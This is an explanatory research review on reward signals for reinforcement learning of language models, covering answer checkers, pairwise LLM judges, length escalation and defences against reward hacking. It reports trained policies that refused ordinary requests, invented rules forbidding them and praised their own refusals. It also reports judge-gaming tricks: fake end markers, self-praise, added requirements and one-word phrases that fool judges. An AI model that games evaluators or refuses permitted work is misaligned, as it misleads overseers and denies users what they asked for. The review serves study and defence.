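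Restricting the judge to outputs with the same check result also limits the harm from its mistakes. Unless the check has made a mistake, the judge never compares a wrong answer with a correct one, so a persuasive wrong answer can't win. But when every output is wrong, the ranking still reinforces some of them. Zhou and colleagues found that the judge tended to prefer structured attempts, such as finding a pattern in small cases, over unsupported guesses. Reinforcing such attempts may help the policy find correct answers later.

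#### Software agents that fail the tests

In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, a software agent's attempt earns its test result, 1 or 0, plus a bonus or penalty for its rank among attempts with the same result, even in groups where some attempts pass and others fail. If this extra amount can't exceed a_fail for failed attempts and a_pass for successful ones, then every successful attempt gets a higher reward than every failed one whenever

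a_fail + a_pass < 1

The main version ranks only failed attempts and gives each one a reward between −0.15 and +0.15, while a successful attempt gets 1. Attempts whose fitted scores lie within half a standard deviation of the average get no extra reward, so small differences in the ranking don't affect the update.

These limits preserve the order of rewards, but GRPO's normalisation still produces full-sized advantages when every attempt in a group fails. The paper also describes a variant that keeps these advantages small by not dividing by the standard deviation.

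On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, Qwen3-14B solved 33.2% of tasks after 270 training steps with ranking rewards added to test results, compared with 31.0% when it trained on test results alone. After 400 steps, the figures were 34.7% and 32.1%. For Qwen3-32B, they were 35.5% and 34.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Qwen3-14B solved 30.9% when the extra rewards were random but kept within the same limits, so its improvement depended on the ranking itself. Ranking only the successful attempts gave 32.0%.

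The policy acted as its own judge, so this gain didn't come from a stronger model's preferences. But the judge was given a reference solution to each task, so the experiment doesn't show whether a policy could rank its own failures as usefully without one.

### Which mistakes each reward makes

A program that checks answers can reject a correct answer because of its form, or accept a wrong one. Aggarwal and colleagues collected 168 answers on which one such program, math-verify, disagreed with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, and compared both verdicts with human labels. Math-verify was right only ten times. The published percentages imply that it accepted 88 wrong answers and rejected 70 correct ones. Because the sample included only disputed answers, these figures don't show math-verify's overall error rate.

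The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B-Base with three different checks. Its average score on a broad set of maths and science benchmarks was 13.3 before training:

| Check | Trained on mostly simple answers | Trained on complex answers |
|---|---|---|
| math-verify | 28.7 | 16.3 |
| general-verifier, a small trained model | 29.9 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30.5 | 31.8 |

The choice of checking method made little difference when most answers were numbers or short expressions. On complex answers, training with general-verifier made the policy worse, even though the verifier had agreed with people on 83% of the disputed cases. This may be because about 17% of the disputed answers it accepted were wrong, compared with 3% for GPT-OSS-120B.

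Wrong acceptances do the most damage on hard problems. If all eight outputs in a group are wrong and the check accepts one, GRPO gives that output an advantage of +2.65. If only one output is correct and the check rejects it, all the rewards are equal, so the policy only misses a chance to learn. Wrong rejections are the greater danger on easy problems, where rejecting one output in a group of correct ones gives a good answer an advantage of −2.65.

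A check on the final answer also ignores how the policy reached it. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound derivation, and a nearly complete solution gets the same zero reward as nonsense. A judge that reads the reasoning can distinguish these cases.

Ranking outputs without checking whether they are correct leads to different mistakes. If only one output in a group of eight is correct, a strict ranking also reinforces three wrong ones, even with a perfect judge. If the judge ranks a persuasive wrong answer first and the correct one second, the wrong answer gets +1.53 and the correct one +1.09. The judge's errors on pairs of programs in *OpenDeepThink* suggest that such misrankings may be common, but final accuracy doesn't show how often they happen during training.

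The two kinds of reward also differ in what the policy can exploit. A rule-based check fails on particular forms of answer, and a programmer can often correct the rule. A confident tone or a detailed justification can sway a judge that compares answers, and the policy can add either to almost any wrong answer.

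## How a policy learns to exploit a comparing judge

Comparing answers lets a judge reward small improvements that it would miss when scoring each answer separately. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that separate scores are more easily swayed by irrelevant features such as length. Experiments by Tripathi and colleagues suggest the opposite. Making the losing answer wordier reversed pairwise verdicts about four times as often as it reversed preferences derived from separate scores. Training will teach a policy to write longer answers if the extra words help it win comparisons.

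### Why the pressure doesn't stop

Suppose a policy writes four stories of equal quality, and the judge always prefers the longer of two. The longest story wins every comparison, so the policy learns to write longer stories. Later in training, all the stories in a group may be at least as long as the longest one was before. The table compares the advantages from comparisons with those from a capped score, which rises with length up to 440 words and then stays at its maximum:

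| Lengths in the group (words) | Advantages from comparisons | Advantages from the capped score |
|---|---|---|
| 380, 400, 420, 440 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 |
| 440, 460, 480, 500 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

With comparisons, a 440-word story gets the highest advantage in the first group and the lowest in the second. The pressure to write more is equally strong in both groups, and it continues until the judge's preference changes or the outputs reach the token limit. With the capped score, the pressure ends once every story has 440 words. A win rate also has a maximum, but the length needed to reach it keeps rising. Confident wording and heavy formatting can escalate in the same way.

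If the judge picks the longer of two equally good outputs only 60% of the time, the longest output in a group of eight still gets an average advantage of about +0.5. Large differences in quality would outweigh this weak bias, but outputs tend to become more alike as the policy improves, so the bias may decide more comparisons later in training.

Capping the reward limits how far the policy can exploit a flaw in the judge but doesn't remove the flaw. In experiments with PPO, *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) found that a lower ceiling on the reward reduced reward hacking. GRPO can weaken this protection because it divides by the standard deviation of the scores. If scores approach the ceiling without reaching it, such as 0.98 and 0.99, this division turns the tiny differences between them into full-sized advantages.

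### Judges that reason first

A judge that reasons before its verdict might be harder to exploit. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using general requests without checkable answers. Their "gold standard" judge, OpenAI's large open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 training examples from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce the scores. The non-reasoning judges learned to give only a score, while the reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and were then trained further with GRPO.

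Each small judge then supplied the rewards for training policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps. The gold judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts but took no direct part in the training.

#### Scoring outputs separately

Most policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually got the maximum score of 9 from their training judge. Their scores from the gold judge improved at first and then declined severely. Larger judges delayed the decline but didn't prevent it.

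Policies trained with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters scored well under both the training judge and the gold judge. Their gold scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

The policies scored highly without giving better answers. The researchers read 100 outputs from one of these policies, based on Llama-3.1-8B, and found the same deception throughout. The policy refused ordinary requests, invented a rule that forbade them, and added a fake positive evaluation of the refusal. The gold judge rated the output highly even when a user had asked for an essay and got none. The judge's prompt already included a warning about outputs designed to win high scores, and rewriting it to target this trick didn't help.

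A judge's agreement with the gold scores didn't predict how training would turn out. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge reached 87.8 and the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge only 85.9. Another 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, trained without the gold judge's reasoning, reached 85.1. Policies trained with it scored poorly with the gold judge, as did those trained with non-reasoning judges.

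Liu and colleagues conclude that training a policy to earn high ratings from the gold judge requires access to that judge's reasoning. But the policies earned these ratings through deception. A likely explanation is that a judge imitating the gold judge's reasoning also inherits its weaknesses, so a policy that learns to fool the imitating judge can also fool the gold judge.

#### Comparing outputs

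The pairwise experiment was smaller because training took about six times as long. The policy was again Llama-3.1-8B, the judges had 8 billion parameters, and the reward was an output's win rate within its group. On fixed pairs, the non-reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge on the winner 90.0% of the time, and the reasoning judge 94.8%. Training with the non-reasoning judge again led to severe reward hacking, while training with the reasoning judge led to high ratings from the gold judge.

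Those ratings also came from deception. The policy inserted false signs that its text had ended, praised its own answer, and added requirements that the user had never stated. Its answer met these requirements, but the competing answer, written without them, did not. Adding requirements is especially suited to comparisons because it makes the competing answer look worse.

The deception also worked on Arena-Hard v2, where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. The table shows the scores with and without "style control", a statistical correction for features such as length and formatting:

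| Model | Creative writing | Creative writing, style control | Hard prompts | Hard prompts, style control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, pointwise reasoning judge | 85.6 | 89.6 | 34.4 | 39.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pairwise reasoning judge | 99.2 | 90.8 | 97.2 | 86.2 |
| OpenAI's o3 | 89.3 | 92.4 | 80.8 | 86.8 |

By these scores, a deceptive 8-billion-parameter model is about as good as o3, or better. The policy trained on comparisons did far better on hard prompts than the one trained on separate scores. This doesn't prove that comparing judges are easier to exploit in general, because the benchmark also compares answers and the pairwise policy trained with a larger judge. The starting model also mattered, since the Qwen policies trained with pointwise reasoning judges scored lower on the benchmark.

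### Which flaws a policy finds first

Llama-3.1-8B needed hundreds of steps to develop its deception, but some judges accept much simpler tricks. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a collapsed training run that revealed this. The policy's outputs shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and often contained only an opening phrase such as "Solution". The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted them as correct even though its prompt included the right answer.

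The researchers then tried ten such phrases and punctuation marks on five sets of questions. On average, Qwen2.5-72B accepted them 66.8% of the time, GPT-4o 14.6% and Claude 4 Sonnet 12.4%.

A list of a judge's flaws doesn't reveal which one a policy will exploit. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, propose that a policy first exploits the pattern that earns the most rewards at the start of training. They call this quantity the pattern's exposure:

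exposure = outputs per step × share of outputs with the pattern × probability that the judge accepts it

Suppose a policy generates 256 outputs per step. A pattern that appears in 3% of them and fools the judge 60% of the time earns about 4.6 rewards per step. One that appears in 0.5% and fools the judge 95% of the time earns about 1.2. The policy should learn the first pattern sooner, although the judge is more vulnerable to the second.

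The researchers tested this on maths problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and judges that had access to the right answer. The policy almost never produced the 14 patterns on its own (19 times in 174,760 outputs), so they first fine-tuned it to produce each one at a chosen rate. In 12 of the 36 main runs, the policy learned to exploit at least one pattern. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6.

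In six further runs, the researchers added only two patterns, in 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples, and again predicted the first exploit correctly every time. Exposure doesn't predict later exploits, because a pattern that the judge accepts more often can replace the dominant one.

In the main runs, policies exploited the judge only on hard problems. Early in training, vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of all outputs on these problems, so an accepted trick got an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems, they accepted nearly two thirds, and the advantage was only 0.7 to 0.8.

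Simple patterns can still fool some newer judges. Lyu and colleagues tested two Qwen models from 2026. One accepted each pattern on at most 1.5% of problems. The other rejected nearly all the patterns but accepted a single opening brace on 84.7% of problems.

Neither study tested comparisons. An empty phrase would probably lose to a serious attempt when a judge sees both, so comparison may prevent this failure. But if every output in a group is an empty phrase, one of them still ranks first, and the reward does not move the policy back toward real answers.

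The idea of exposure should carry over more easily. In a comparison, the important quantities are how often a pattern appears and how far its win rate against the policy's ordinary outputs exceeds one half. Length and tone already vary in nearly every group, so a policy may exploit a judge's preferences about them before it finds any rarer trick. Easy prompts would probably offer less protection than in Lyu and colleagues' runs. The average win rate is one half in every group, so a trick that beats good answers gets a large advantage on any prompt.

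### Defences

#### Staying close to the starting model

A KL penalty makes it costly for the policy to move away from the starting model, but rank rewards keep pushing. A simplified calculation shows how far the policy can drift when the judge always prefers the longer output. Suppose output lengths follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and training changes only the average. In large groups, GRPO's push and the penalty balance when the average length has risen by

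0.98 · s / β

where β is the weight of the penalty. If s is 40 words and β is 0.1, the average rises by about 390 words. With β at 0.01, it rises by about 3,900. The penalty does stop the drift, but stories that began at 400 words would almost double in length even with the larger weight.

The experimental evidence is mixed. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, raising the weight from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the training reward but improved the policy's win rate. Liu and colleagues tried four weights from 0.001 to 0.1 with their largest non-reasoning judge, and the policy exploited the judge at every weight.

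*Gradient regularisation* instead penalises the steepness of the reward. If J is the average reward, training maximises

J − γ · ‖∇J‖²

where ∇J is the gradient of J with respect to the policy's parameters and γ is the weight of the penalty. This favours policies whose reward barely changes when their parameters change slightly. The idea is that exploits often sit on narrow peaks of the reward.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) tested a KL penalty and gradient regularisation on school maths problems. A small judge, given the right answer, scored each output from 1 to 5. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy's real accuracy was 37.5% before training. Training lowered it to 1.9% without either penalty, but raised it to 55.5% with the KL penalty and 67.8% with gradient regularisation.

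The researchers warn that their method could also favour a broad region where the reward is wrong. A general preference for longer outputs may be an example, because it doesn't depend on a narrow trick. None of their runs used comparisons as the reward.

#### Blocking known flaws

Length rules kept SERL's summaries from growing, but a rule against one flaw doesn't stop a policy from exploiting others. Style control lowered the pairwise policy's score on hard prompts from 97.2 to 86.2, which was still level with o3. Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs with a rule that rejected the first pattern the policy had exploited. The policy then exploited a different pattern, only 10 or 20 steps later than in the original runs.

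Retraining the judge can protect against a family of tricks. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 empty opening sentences, labelled as wrong answers, to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The resulting 7-billion-parameter judge accepted their ten test phrases only 0.1% of the time, and it still agreed closely with people on ordinary answers. But a policy could find tricks that don't resemble the new examples.

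#### More judges, more votes and fixed anchors

Using several judges helps only if they have different weaknesses. Liu and colleagues recommend using several but didn't test it. In their experiments, the same policy fooled a small Qwen judge, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, so a majority vote of those three would probably have failed too.

Taking more votes from a single judge is even less reliable. Zhao and colleagues had each judge reason before answering and took the majority of five votes. This lowered the rate at which Qwen2.5-72B accepted empty phrases from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised the 7-billion-parameter version's rate from 12.6% to 40.4%.

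Fixed anchors put a ceiling back on the reward. Once an output beats every anchor, making it longer adds no reward, so the escalation would stop. However, a policy can still reach the ceiling by deception. Without style control, Liu and colleagues' pairwise policy beat the baseline models' fixed answers on Arena-Hard more than 95% of the time.

#### Reading the outputs

Liu and colleagues discovered the deception by reading outputs, which takes little time compared with training. If 5% of a policy's outputs contain a trick, a random sample of 100 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. If only 1% do, the chance is 63%. Sudden changes during training can indicate when to read outputs, such as the jump in gold scores in Liu and colleagues' runs or the sharp drop in output length in Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run. Reading is less effective at catching gradual changes, such as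 an increasingly confident tone, especially if the tone appeals to the reader as well as the judge.

### Evaluating with similar judges

If the judges used for training and evaluation both prefer longer answers, a policy can improve its results in both by writing more, even if its answers are no better. Using the same model in both roles makes this especially likely. A different evaluator reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Liu and colleagues' policy still fooled GPT-4.1, which had no role in training and received different prompts.

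Researchers often defend such evaluations by reporting how often the evaluator agrees with people. For ArenaRL, they agreed 73.9% of the time. Random choices between two outputs would agree with people about half the time, so the evaluators capture some of what people value. The trained labelers in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* agreed with one another about as often, though on different tasks.

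An agreement rate doesn't show which side the disagreements favour. ArenaRL won 41.8% of comparisons on Open-Travel, up from 16.4% before reinforcement learning. If the evaluators disagreed with people on 26.1% of those comparisons, the win rate according to people could be between 15.7% and 67.9%. The whole gain would disappear at the lower end, where people would have called every disputed comparison a loss. If the disagreements were evenly split between wins and losses, the win rate would stay at 41.8%. Researchers can narrow this range by reporting disagreements separately for wins and losses.

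How closely a judge agrees with people also depends on which outputs they assess. Qwen2.5-72B agreed closely with people on 500 ordinary answers, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Yet it accepted two thirds of the empty phrases, which ordinary answers rarely resemble. Training rewards a policy for producing outputs that the judge wrongly accepts, so researchers should measure agreement on outputs from the end of training. They can also ask people to compare the trained policy with the starting model, as Jia and colleagues did for *Writing-Zero*.
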